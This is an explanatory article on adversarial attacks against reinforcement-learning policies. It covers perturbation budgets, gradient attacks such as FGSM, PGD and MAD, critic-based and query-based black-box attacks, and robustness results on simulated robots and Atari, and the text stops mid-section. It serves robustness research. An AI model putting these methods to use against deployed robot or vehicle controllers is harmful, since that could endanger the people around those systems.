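# White-box and black-box adversaries in training robust reinforcement-learning policies

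## What an attacker can see and what it can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. This training produces a policy, a function that takes in an observation and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and its parameters are the network's adjustable numbers. Engineers have trained such policies to play games, control robots, drive cars and manage energy use.

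A policy that performs well in training can fail badly when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs or its surroundings. Researchers call whatever chooses those changes the adversary, and the policy under attack the victim. A white-box adversary can read the victim's parameters and everything computed from them, while a black-box adversary has to work from the victim's outputs, its behaviour or recordings of that behaviour. Developers also use both kinds in adversarial training, where the victim learns its task while an adversary disturbs it. They hope that the resulting policy will withstand later attacks, or accidental hazards such as a slippery floor.

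### A walking robot

One common test bed, the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, simulates a two-legged robot that can move only forwards, backwards, up and down. At each step the policy receives 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of six joints, and nine velocities. It then outputs six numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques at the joints. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds each, or eight simulated seconds.

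The reward at each step is one point for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for large torques. The episode ends if the torso drops below 0.8 metres or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees). The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, a walker that stands still for the full episode earns close to 1,000 points, and one that moves at two metres per second earns close to 3,000. An adversary that topples the faster walker at step 100 leaves it with about 300 points, and most of the loss is the reward it would have earned in the remaining steps.

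Many training methods use a second network, the critic, which estimates the return still to come. The estimate may depend on the state alone, written V(s), or on the state and an action, written Q(s, a). A good critic gives a low value to a posture from which the walker is likely to fall, so it can help an attacker find such postures.

### Four places to interfere

Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted attacks by what the attacker disturbs: the observations, the actions, or the dynamics, which are the rules for how the world responds to an action. On the walker, an observation attack adds small errors to the 17 readings. An action attack alters the six torques before they reach the motors. A dynamics attack changes the friction of the floor or the mass of a leg, or pushes the torso. Xiao and colleagues also describe ways these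 attacks could happen outside a simulator, including malicious software in a camera's image processing, a Bluetooth flaw that lets an attacker rewrite control signals, and a road surface with altered properties.

An attacker can also act through the behaviour of another agent. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied contests between two simulated robots in which the adversary controls the victim's opponent. The adversary cannot tamper with the victim's sensors and can only move its own body, which the victim observes. They argued that this case is realistic because a pedestrian can step in front of a car but cannot add noise to chosen pixels of the car's camera image.

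A false reading affects the robot only if it changes the policy's next decision, whereas a push moves the robot directly and so affects every later state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, bases its classification on this difference. Its two main classes are altered observations and altered dynamics, and it puts action attacks in the second because a changed torque changes the effect of the policy's choice on the world. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies attacks by whether they target the state, action, reward or model. Tampering with rewards is an attack on training, since a finished policy no longer uses them. The attacks discussed here target a finished policy whose parameters stay fixed, and adversarial training tries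 to prepare the policy for them.

An adversary without limits would always win, so researchers impose a perturbation budget, ε. For observations, the usual rule is that no single reading may change by more than ε, written ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε for a perturbation δ. The value of ε means little without its units. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies ε to the raw sensor values, before the victim rescales them, and therefore sets a separate budget for each environment. On the walker, a raw budget of 0.05 would permit an error of five centimetres in the height of the torso, about three degrees in each joint angle and 0.05 metres per second in the forward speed. An opponent in a two-robot contest has no ε and is limited only by the physics of its own body.

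### Five levels of sight

Adversaries that can change the same things may know different amounts about the victim. Two attackers may both be able to corrupt the walker's 17 readings, while one has a full copy of the network and the other has only a few recorded walks. An adversary's knowledge can also fall between these extremes. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary that could read the victim's activations (the intermediate values that a network computes on the way to its output), value estimates and action probabilities at every step, but did not use derivatives of the victim.

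| What the adversary obtains from the victim | What it can do with it | Example | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, and hence gradients | Calculate which small change to an observation most alters the action | Gradient attacks such as FGSM and PGD | White-box |
| Activations and value estimates, read while the victim runs | Use them as extra input when choosing its own move | Casper and colleagues | White-box |
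| Action probabilities or scores, on request | Try many altered observations and compare the answers, or train an imitation | Xiao and colleagues | Black-box |
| Chosen actions and the rewards that follow | Learn by trial and error what makes the victim fail | Gleave and colleagues | Black-box |
| Recorded demonstrations | Train a surrogate, attack the surrogate, and apply the result to the victim | Fan and colleagues | Black-box |

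An attacker who holds the parameters can run the network and, with a copy of the environment, produce everything further down the list. An attacker without them may need many queries. Xiao and colleagues describe an attack that estimates the victim's gradient by slightly raising and then lowering each input and comparing the outputs. This takes two queries per input, or 34 per step for the walker and more than 14,000 for a single 84 by 84 greyscale image.

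The bottom row of the table covers the attack by Fan and colleagues, whose attacker got nothing from each victim except 20 recorded episodes, 6,000 transitions in all. The recordings did not have to come from the victim, as long as they showed the same task being performed safely. But the attacker also had an environment that matched the task, where it could train its own policy.

Access to the environment is thus a separate resource, which the terms "white-box" and "black-box" do not describe. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), an early comparison of the two settings, the black-box attacker had the simulator but not the victim's network, and perhaps did not know the learning algorithm either. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lets a black-box attacker interact with the undisturbed environment and train a substitute policy there,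 possibly with a different algorithm from the victim's. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that training a surrogate from scratch requires the original training environment, while training one by imitation requires either observation-action pairs or the ability to query the victim. A real-world attacker may have none of these.

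The black-box label covers attackers with very different access to the victim. Gleave and colleagues allowed their adversary unlimited play against the victim, while Fan and colleagues allowed no contact before the attack began. A comparison between white-box and black-box results can depend on which kind of black-box attacker the researchers meant.

Definitions of a white-box adversary also vary. Schott and colleagues define it as one with complete knowledge of the victim's architecture, parameters and training data. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, lists weights, gradients, training data and internal representations as alternatives, so access to any one of them would seem to be enough. The survey adds a gray-box adversary, which may know the architecture or part of the state, and a system-level adversary, which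 may have access to network links, credentials or the messages that robots send each other.

### The shared objective

Attack and defence are two halves of one optimisation problem. Let π be the victim's policy, ν the adversary, o<sub>t</sub> the true observation at step t, δ<sub>t</sub> the error that the adversary adds to it, and r<sub>t</sub> the victim's reward. For an observation attack the problem reads:

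$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_{t}\Big]\quad\text{where}\quad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid o_t+\delta_t),\quad \|\delta_t\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The inner part of the formula describes the attack, in which the adversary looks for the errors that most reduce a fixed victim's expected return within the budget. The outer part describes the defence, in which the developer looks for the policy with the highest expected return under its worst-case attack. The formula has the same form for other kinds of attack, but δ<sub>t</sub> becomes a change in torque, a push, or an opponent's move.

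Gleave and colleagues observed that when the victim is fixed, the inner part becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem for the adversary. The victim is then part of the adversary's environment. Even with a perfect model of the physics, the adversary has no model of the victim's behavior, so it has to learn by playing against the victim.

Nobody can solve the full problem exactly for a realistic neural policy. Schott and colleagues call it highly intractable and instead pair the victim with an adversary that pursues its own objective. That objective may be to lower the victim's long-term return, but often it is to change the victim's action at the current step as much as possible. This short-term substitute takes much less computation, but the largest change in the walker's torques need not be the one that makes it fall. The choice of attack affects every robustness figure in the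 field, because any particular attack leaves the victim with a return at least as high as the true minimum. A policy's return under a weak attack is therefore only an optimistic estimate of its worst case.

The adversary's budget, which limits how much it can change, also has to be set carefully. If the budget is too large, the agent can't rely on its observations to choose actions. Schott and colleagues warn that the best robust policy then degenerates towards choosing every action with equal probability.

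Some attackers have goals other than lowering the victim's return. Fan and colleagues maximise the victim's safety violations, which can rise without any fall in reward. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) trains an adversary to alter the victim's actions so that the victim reaches a goal the attacker chose. Both attacks use the same methods as attacks that lower the return, but they optimise a different score.

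### Two meanings of "gradient"

A gradient is a list of derivatives that gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest when several numbers can change at once. Researchers who study adversaries use the word for two different calculations, and treating them as the same causes a good deal of confusion about black-box attacks.

An input gradient is the derivative of the victim's output, or of some loss computed from it, with respect to the victim's observation. For the walker, it is 17 numbers, one per reading, each measuring how much a small error in that reading would change the action. Computing it exactly requires the parameters of the victim's network, because the calculation works backwards through the network.

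A policy gradient is the derivative of expected return with respect to the parameters of the policy that is learning. When an adversary is itself a neural network with parameters φ, it can improve by following its own policy gradient, and it needs no sight of the victim to do so. Write R for the adversary's return and b<sub>t</sub> for its action in state s<sub>t</sub>. The standard identity is:

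$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_t\nabla_\phi\log\nu_\phi(b_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The probability of a whole episode is a product of the environment's transition probabilities, the victim's action probabilities and the adversary's action probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the adversary's terms depend on its parameters φ, so the victim's and environment's terms drop out of the derivative. The adversary therefore needs only a record of what it did and how well the episode went.

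Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary for 20 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, without giving it access to the victim's weights or activations. A black-box attack can therefore use gradients. The term "gradient-free" properly describes methods such as evolutionary search, which compare the outcomes of trials without computing derivatives. Fan and colleagues went further and used input gradients in a black-box attack, computing them through the attacker's own surrogate policy and learned model of the robot's motion.

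White-box access does not guarantee a usable input gradient. In the two-player football game that Casper and colleagues used, the adversary can influence the victim only through its moves in the game, and it cannot backpropagate through the game from its reward to those moves. Their adversary used its access to the victim's internals as extra information and still learned by policy gradients.

Schott and colleagues label methods as white-box or black-box by what they require from the victim. Attacks that compute a fresh perturbation for each observation are white-box if they use the victim's gradients and black-box if they search without them. Under this scheme, an adversary trained by reinforcement learning requires only black-box access. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), in which a learned adversary disturbs the victim's physics during training, is therefore a black-box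 method. So is alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), in which the adversary perturbs the victim's observations instead.

White-box attacks include PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), in which a trained network picks a direction for the victim's action and a gradient attack then finds the observation error that moves the action that way. The second stage always needs the victim's gradients. The adversarial transformer network (ATN) uses the victim's gradients during training but not during the attack. An attacker could therefore train an ATN on an open copy of a policy, then use it where the policy's parameters are inaccessible.

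### Who has which access

Normally, only developers have access to everything in the table. Xiao and colleagues note that owners generally keep trained policies private to avoid easy attacks, and *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls complete knowledge of a deployed policy impractical for an attacker. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage for defenders, who can debug a policy with methods that its attackers cannot use. They add that a developer who offers a system only through an online interface can limit the number of trials an outsider gets.

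In adversarial training, using a black-box adversary is a choice. A developer who trains a walker against a RARL adversary could read all of the walker's parameters but doesn't need to. Schott and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that varied disturbances also prepare a policy for ordinary uncertainty and for changes in its environment.

Openly releasing a policy's weights gives outsiders the same access to it as its developer. Casper and colleagues report that licence obligations forced Tesla to publish Autopilot's code in 2019, which made the system easier for a Tencent laboratory to probe. Clearer examples come from research: Gleave and colleagues attacked policies whose weights other researchers had already published, as did Fan and colleagues in four of their five environments. Both teams could have used the gradients in these cases, and treated the policies as black boxes only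 because their experiments required it.

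## Attacks that follow the policy's gradients

A white-box attacker who corrupts the walker's readings can use the policy's input gradient, rather than guesswork, to push every reading in the harmful direction. Researchers first used this method to make image classifiers mislabel pictures, and in 2017 several groups applied it to policies.

### One attacked time step

The attacker repeats the same calculation at every step of the episode:

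1. The environment produces the true observation o<sub>t</sub>, and the attacker intercepts it.
2. The attacker runs a copy of the victim's network on o<sub>t</sub> to find the action it would produce.
3. From that output the attacker computes a loss L, a single number meant to rise as the action gets worse.
4. A backward pass through the network gives the input gradient of L.
5. The attacker turns the gradient into a perturbation δ<sub>t</sub>, keeps every entry between −ε and ε, and sends o<sub>t</sub> + δ<sub>t</sub> to the victim.
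6. The victim acts on the false observation, and the environment responds to the altered action from the true state.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds the perturbation in one move:

$$\delta_t=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{o}L(o_t)\big)$$

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, so every reading moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear function, no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more. For a neural network, the formula is an approximation that treats the network as linear over a distance of ε. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, the approximation works because deep networks often learn functions with surprisingly large linear pieces.

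For example, a policy might compute one action from three readings as a = 0.8o<sub>1</sub> − 0.5o<sub>2</sub> + 0.1o<sub>3</sub>, with an attacker able to change each reading by up to ε = 0.1. To raise the action, the attacker can use the action itself as the loss. The gradient is then (0.8, −0.5, 0.1) for every observation, so the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the action by 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.14. An attacker without the gradient might choose the three signs at random. The eight equally likely patterns raise or lower the action by 0.14, 0.12, 0.04 or 0.02, with an average magnitude of 0.08.

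Following the gradient gives less than a twofold advantage over random noise here, but the advantage grows with the number of inputs, because random errors largely cancel while errors whose signs match the gradient add up. In a linear policy with n equally weighted inputs, the gradient-sign perturbation moves the action about 1.25√n times as far as an average random pattern. That is a factor of about 5 for 17 readings, and about 210 for the 28,224 numbers in a stack of four 84 by 84 images, a common input for policies that play Atari games. Unequal weights reduce the advantage. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, found a large gap on the Atari game Pong. Random noise did their policy little harm at size 0.02 and a lot at 0.05, while FGSM succeeded at far smaller sizes. They ran their later attacks with ε = 0.001.

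Projected gradient descent (PGD) does not rely on one gradient for the whole budget. It takes several smaller steps of size η and recalculates the gradient after each:

$$\delta^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big[\delta^{(k)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(o_t+\delta^{(k)})\big)\Big],\qquad \delta^{(0)}=0$$

The operator Π<sub>ε</sub> clips each entry to the range from −ε to ε. On the linear policy above, PGD ends at the same perturbation as FGSM because the gradient never changes. In a neural network, the gradient's signs can flip between steps, and PGD can adjust the perturbation accordingly. According to Schott and colleagues, FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass per observation, while PGD needs tens to hundreds. A live attack on the walker would have to complete all of these passes within 0.008 seconds.

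Both methods severely reduced the performance of the policies of their time. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, FGSM with ε = 0.001 often cut the return by half or more across four Atari games and three training algorithms. An 8-bit image cannot store a change that small, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers after the software has converted the image. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used ε = 1/255, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store. Ten steps of PGD made its ordinary Pong policy go from winning every point to losing every point.

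The attacker can also concentrate the perturbation on a few pixels. A limit of 0.001 on each of 28,224 inputs allows a total change of about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* reports that concentrating the change this way did the most damage for a given ε. In one Pong frame, the perturbation added a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations computed on one policy also harmed separately trained policies, though less.

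### What the loss measures

The gradient gives the direction that raises the loss fastest, but a higher loss does not always mean a lower return. The early Atari attacks treated the victim's preferred action a* as the correct answer and tried to make it less probable by raising the loss L = −log π(a* | o<sub>t</sub> + δ). This assumes that the victim plays well. The method also needs adjusting for deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate a value for each action and always take the action with the highest value. A small change in the input usually leaves that choice unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker therefore converts the values into probabilities to compute the gradient, while the victim still takes the action with the highest value.

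Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, objected that making the best action less likely does not necessarily make the worst one more likely. If three actions have values of 10, 9 and 0, pushing the victim from the best action to the second-best lowers the value by 1, while pushing it to the worst lowers it by 10. Their attack therefore raises the probability of the action with the lowest value. It also tries several distances along the gradient and keeps the perturbation whose resulting action has the lowest value in the true state.

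They compared this attack with FGSM and a random search on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The random search tried many perturbations and kept the one the critic rated most harmful. Their gradient attack did the most damage, followed by the random search and then FGSM. A search without gradients can thus do more damage than FGSM if it has a good measure of harm, at least with so few inputs (four for the pole and two for the car) and many tries against FGSM's one. Plain gradient descent, which kept its final point without checking it against the critic, also did less damage than the random search, so that check may explain much of the gain.

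For continuous actions such as the walker's torques, the attacker can lower the critic's estimate directly. Pattanaik and colleagues used the gradient of Q(o<sub>t</sub> + δ, π(o<sub>t</sub> + δ)), which also rewards the attacker for making the observation look like a bad state. But changing the observation doesn't change the environment's true state, so Zhang and colleagues corrected the formula to lower Q(o<sub>t</sub>, π(o<sub>t</sub> + δ)), the value of taking the altered action in the true state. They found the corrected form more successful.

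Many policies, including those trained with PPO, come with a critic that estimates only V(s). An attacker who minimizes V(o<sub>t</sub> + δ) finds a false posture from which the walker would probably fall. The victim then responds to that posture, but its response may be harmless in the walker's true posture.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed an attack that needs no critic. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack makes the victim's action distribution as different as possible from the clean one:

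$$L_{\mathrm{MAD}}(\delta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o_t)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o_t+\delta)\big)$$

D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Many continuous policies draw their actions from a bell curve whose centre μ depends on the observation and whose spread Σ does not. For these policies, the loss is half of (μ − μ′)<sup>⊤</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>(μ − μ′), where μ′ is the centre after the attack.

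At δ = 0 the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. FGSM would therefore have no gradient to use if it started from the clean observation. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the gradient and take several steps. Schott and colleagues list MAD as needing one forward and one backward pass, but the published attack needs more.

A theorem by Zhang and colleagues gives some support for this loss. For a fixed victim, let V be its value without an attack and Ṽ its value under the strongest possible attack. Then

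$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\le \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\tfrac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

Here ŝ ranges over the false observations within the budget, R is the reward at one step, and D<sub>TV</sub> is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A policy whose action probabilities barely change therefore cannot lose much reward, though a large change of action may also be harmless. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while no attack can reduce the return by more than 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only when D<sub>TV</sub> is below about 0.01.

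*Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025) criticises attacks that compute the gradient from a single sampled action, because that gradient reflects only a local weakness of the policy. Its attack maximises the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap, instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. However, when the policy outputs a normal distribution with a fixed spread, this distance is exactly a quarter of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the same perturbation maximises both. The best perturbations can differ only when the spread also depends on the observation or the policy has another form.

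### Learning a critic for the attack

The critic that comes with a policy may be inaccurate, or its developer may have discarded it after training. The Robust Sarsa attack, also by Zhang and colleagues, trains a new one. The attacker lets the victim act undisturbed and records each state s, action a, reward r, next state s′ and next action a′. A network Q<sub>θ</sub> then learns to minimise

$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q_\theta(s_i',a_i')-Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\approx a_i}\big[Q_\theta(s_i,\hat a)-Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\big]^2$$

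The first sum makes the value of each action agree with the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next action, as in the standard Sarsa (state, action, reward, state, action) method. The second sum penalises the critic if its estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly. Without this penalty, the critic's estimate might drop steeply where the victim's true return hardly changes, and the attacker would follow those drops.

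The table gives the average return over 50 episodes for ordinary PPO policies that control three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, Walker2D, and the more complex Humanoid. The budgets apply to normalised readings.

| Attack (Zhang and colleagues) | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2D, ε = 0.05 | Humanoid, ε = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
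| Lower V(o<sub>t</sub> + δ) | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| MAD | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |
| Robust Sarsa and MAD combined | 734 | 927 | 884 |

On Walker2D, the victim scored between 914 and 4,589 points against attackers with the same gradients and budget, depending on the loss they used. MAD and the attack that lowers V did about as little harm as random noise. A developer who had tested the victim only with these two attacks would have thought it robust.

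Robust Sarsa had an advantage in this comparison because Zhang and colleagues tried several values of λ and kept the most damaging critic. No single loss was best for all three robots. Removing the penalty weakened the attack on the walker, which scored 2,225 points instead of 914, but cut Humanoid's return to 716, lower than any figure in the table.

Schott and colleagues list Robust Sarsa among the methods that extend white-box attacks to the black-box setting. That is correct for training the critic, which needs only recordings of the victim. The attack on observations is different, because the attacker must also know how a false reading changes the action. By the chain rule, the gradient is

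$$\nabla_\delta\,Q_\theta\big(o_t,\pi(o_t+\delta)\big)=\Big(\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial o}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_a Q_\theta(o_t,a)$$

The attacker can compute ∇<sub>a</sub>Q<sub>θ</sub> from its own critic, but computing ∂π/∂o requires the parameters of the victim's policy. Robust Sarsa as used in the table is therefore a white-box attack. Zhang and colleagues describe a black-box version that alters the victim's actions instead of its observations. The attacker changes the action to lower Q<sub>θ</sub>, which doesn't require differentiating the policy. To attack observations without the parameters, the attacker would need a surrogate policy in addition to the critic.

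### The largest change now and the largest loss later

The main weakness of all these attacks is that they solve a separate problem at each time step and ignore the effects on later steps. For example, suppose an undisturbed walking robot earns 10 points per step in a two-step episode, or 20 in all. At the first step, the attacker can choose between two perturbations within its budget. One changes the action by 0.14 and makes the robot take a short, clumsy step that leaves it firmly on both feet. The other changes the action by 0.06 and makes the robot lean slightly forward.

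| First perturbation | Change in action | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2, no further attack | Reward at step 2, attacked again | Total if attacked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy step | 0.14 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Forward lean | 0.06 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

An attacker who maximises the change in action or minimises the immediate reward chooses the clumsy step. So does an attacker who relies on a perfect critic of the undisturbed victim, because that critic assigns 4 + 10 = 14 to the clumsy step and 9 + 10 = 19 to the lean. But the lean leaves the robot where a second attack can topple it, so an attacker who plans for both steps chooses the lean and limits the victim to 9 points instead of 14.

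The critic-based attacks above share this limitation. They take later rewards into account, but their critics learned from a victim that nobody was attacking. The strongest adversary has to count its own future attacks as well. Zhang and colleagues show that the victim's value under such an adversary satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big]$$

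where B(s) is the set of false observations that the budget allows and p gives the probabilities of the next state. In the example, Ṽ after the first step is 10 for the clumsy step and 0 for the lean, so the minimum over both options is 9. Applying the equation repeatedly leads to the exact answer, but the attacker needs to know p and must check every false observation in every state. That is possible only for small problems.

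The "enchanting" attack of 2017 was an early attempt to look ahead. It used a predictive model to find actions that lead to a bad state and a gradient attack to make the victim take them. Pattanaik and colleagues objected that it followed randomly generated action sequences, although the victim's value function already contains information about which actions are worst. In the later PA-AD attack, a trained network does the planning.

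Short-sighted attacks can still do serious damage. The Robust Sarsa attack cut the walker's return by about four-fifths. But when such an attack fails, the policy isn't necessarily robust. The attacker may have used a poor loss or missed a plan that needs several steps, and under gradient masking the gradient can be a poor guide to which perturbations do harm.

### Timing and persistence

In 2017, Kos and Song used the victim's value function to decide when to attack a Pong policy. They applied FGSM only in frames where the estimated value of the unperturbed image exceeded 1.4, reasoning that an attack does most damage when the victim is about to score. This took about 120 perturbed frames per episode and was very effective, while perturbing every tenth frame took about 125 and had much less effect. Later methods chose moments by other signals, such as how strongly the victim prefers one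 action over the rest. With good timing, an attack needs fewer perturbed frames and is harder to notice, but the perturbation in each chosen frame still comes from a single-step loss.

In another test, Kos and Song computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reused it in the frames between. This did as much harm as computing a new one for every frame, so on their policy a perturbation remained harmful for several frames after the one it was made for.

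Keeping a perturbation similar from frame to frame seems to matter more against newer agents that have a memory. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and combines successive camera images into an internal state. On a simulated walking task, with a large budget of ε = 24/255, MAD lowered the return by only 1.84%, from 952 to 935, while a fixed pattern added to every image lowered it by 23.25%. Wang and colleagues argue that the agent's memory dilutes perturbations that vary from frame to frame. Their own attack, which lowered the return by 26.07%, first runs PGD on undisturbed images to find 32 directions that lower the critic's value. It then searches only among combinations of these directions and blends each perturbation with the previous one.

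The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MAD, because Wang and colleagues allowed only a few gradient steps per image and MAD starts where its gradient is zero. Their attack also lowers the critic's value of the false observation, much like the loss that barely affected the PPO walker. The attack may work better on DreamerV3 because a false image stays in the agent's memory and can affect later actions as well as the current one.

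## Attacks that only query, imitate or watch the policy

An attacker without the victim's parameters cannot compute the input gradient by backpropagation. If they can see the victim's outputs, they can estimate the gradient from queries or search for a harmful perturbation without using gradients. They can also train a surrogate model and use its gradient. If they cannot query the victim at all, recordings of the task may be enough to build the surrogate. These methods differ in how many queries, how many recordings and how much time in the environment they need.

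### Estimating the gradient from queries

Finite differences measure the gradient one entry at a time. The attacker raises one reading by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the losses computed from the victim's two answers:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}\approx\frac{L(o_t+h\,e_i)-L(o_t-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here e<sub>i</sub> is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. After repeating this for every reading, the attacker can run FGSM with the estimate in place of the true gradient. On the linear policy a = 0.8o<sub>1</sub> − 0.5o<sub>2</sub> + 0.1o<sub>3</sub>, with h = 0.01, the two queries for the first reading return actions that differ by 0.016. Dividing by 0.02 gives the correct weight of 0.8, and six queries recover all three weights exactly. For a smooth nonlinear policy, Xiao and colleagues show that the error in each entry of the estimate shrinks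 in proportion to h².

Estimating one gradient takes two queries per input, or 34 queries for the walker and 56,448 for a stack of four 84 by 84 frames. The walker chooses an action 125 times a second, so a live attack would need 4,250 queries a second. An Atari policy that acts on every fourth frame of a 60-frame-per-second game makes 15 decisions a second, so attacking it live would take almost 850,000 queries a second. Ten steps of PGD would multiply both rates by ten.

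A linear policy with n equal weights of size w shows what the attacker gets for these queries. The gradient-sign perturbation moves the output by nεw. A random pattern of signs moves it by εw times the absolute value of a sum of n random signs, which averages about √(2n/π) when n is large. The ratio between the two is

$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{2n/\pi}}=\sqrt{\frac{\pi n}{2}}$$

This formula gives the factors of about 5 for the walker and 210 for a stack of Atari frames, for which the attacker makes 34 and 56,448 queries respectively. The calculation treats the network as linear, so the ratio for a real network will differ.

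Xiao and colleagues found a way to estimate the gradient with fewer queries for images, in which the pixels that matter most tend to lie close together. Their method measures the gradient at some randomly chosen pixels, keeps those where it exceeds a threshold, and then measures only their neighbours. On a driving simulator, ten rounds took about 1,230 queries per image and 100 rounds took about 6,000, compared with 14,112 to measure every pixel of one 84 by 84 frame. The attacks did similar damage. The method has no obvious use on the walker, whose 17 readings have no spatial layout, but measuring all of them takes only 34 queries.

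Even 1,230 queries per image were too slow for a live attack, so Xiao and colleagues also tried adding a single perturbation to every later frame. They computed it by averaging the estimated gradients over the 20% of the first k frames in which the victim's action values varied most, since the choice of action should matter most there. On Pong, k = 10 was enough for a strong attack, while the driving game Enduro needed about 160. A fixed pattern of random noise had little effect on the driving simulator. Kos and Song had seen a perturbation stay harmful for several frames, and these results suggest that some stay harmful for a whole episode.

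Finite differences need detailed outputs from the victim. If it returns only its chosen action, a tiny change in one pixel almost never changes the output, so nearly every entry of the estimated gradient is zero. If it samples its actions at random, two queries with the same observation can return different outputs, and dividing by a small 2h magnifies the difference, so the attacker has to average over many more queries. Gradient masking also makes finite-difference estimates misleading, because they approximate the same local slope that a white-box attacker would compute.

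### Searching without a gradient

Random search avoids the local slope altogether. The attacker tries a change, keeps it if the victim's answer gets worse, and tries another. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed an efficient version for image classifiers:

1. The attacker covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each brighter or darker by ε at random.
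2. They pick a square at a random position and set the perturbation inside it to either +ε or −ε, separately for each colour channel.
3. They query the classifier and compute the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others.
4. If this margin has shrunk, they keep the new square. Otherwise they restore the old values.
5. They repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the classifier makes a mistake or the queries run out.

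Every candidate uses the full perturbation budget at almost every pixel, because Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful perturbations usually do. With 10,000 queries available, the schedule halves the area of the squares eight times. If the first square covered a tenth of an 84 by 84 image, the squares would shrink from 27 pixels wide to 2. On a standard set of photographs, the attack averaged between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier method of its kind.

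The squares work well against convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and react strongly when a whole patch changes together. A network that takes 17 numbers from a robot as input has no such filters, so the square shape offers no advantage. The margin in step 3 also requires a score for each class or action. For continuous torques, the attacker has to use another score, such as the distance between the old and new torques.

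Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, searched for the smallest change that would fool an Atari policy. Their attacker can see the probability of each action but not the network. Each candidate perturbation is a list of pixel positions and values, and its score is

$$\tilde D(\delta)=\max_{j\neq o}\pi(a_j\mid o_t+\delta)-\pi(a_o\mid o_t+\delta)$$

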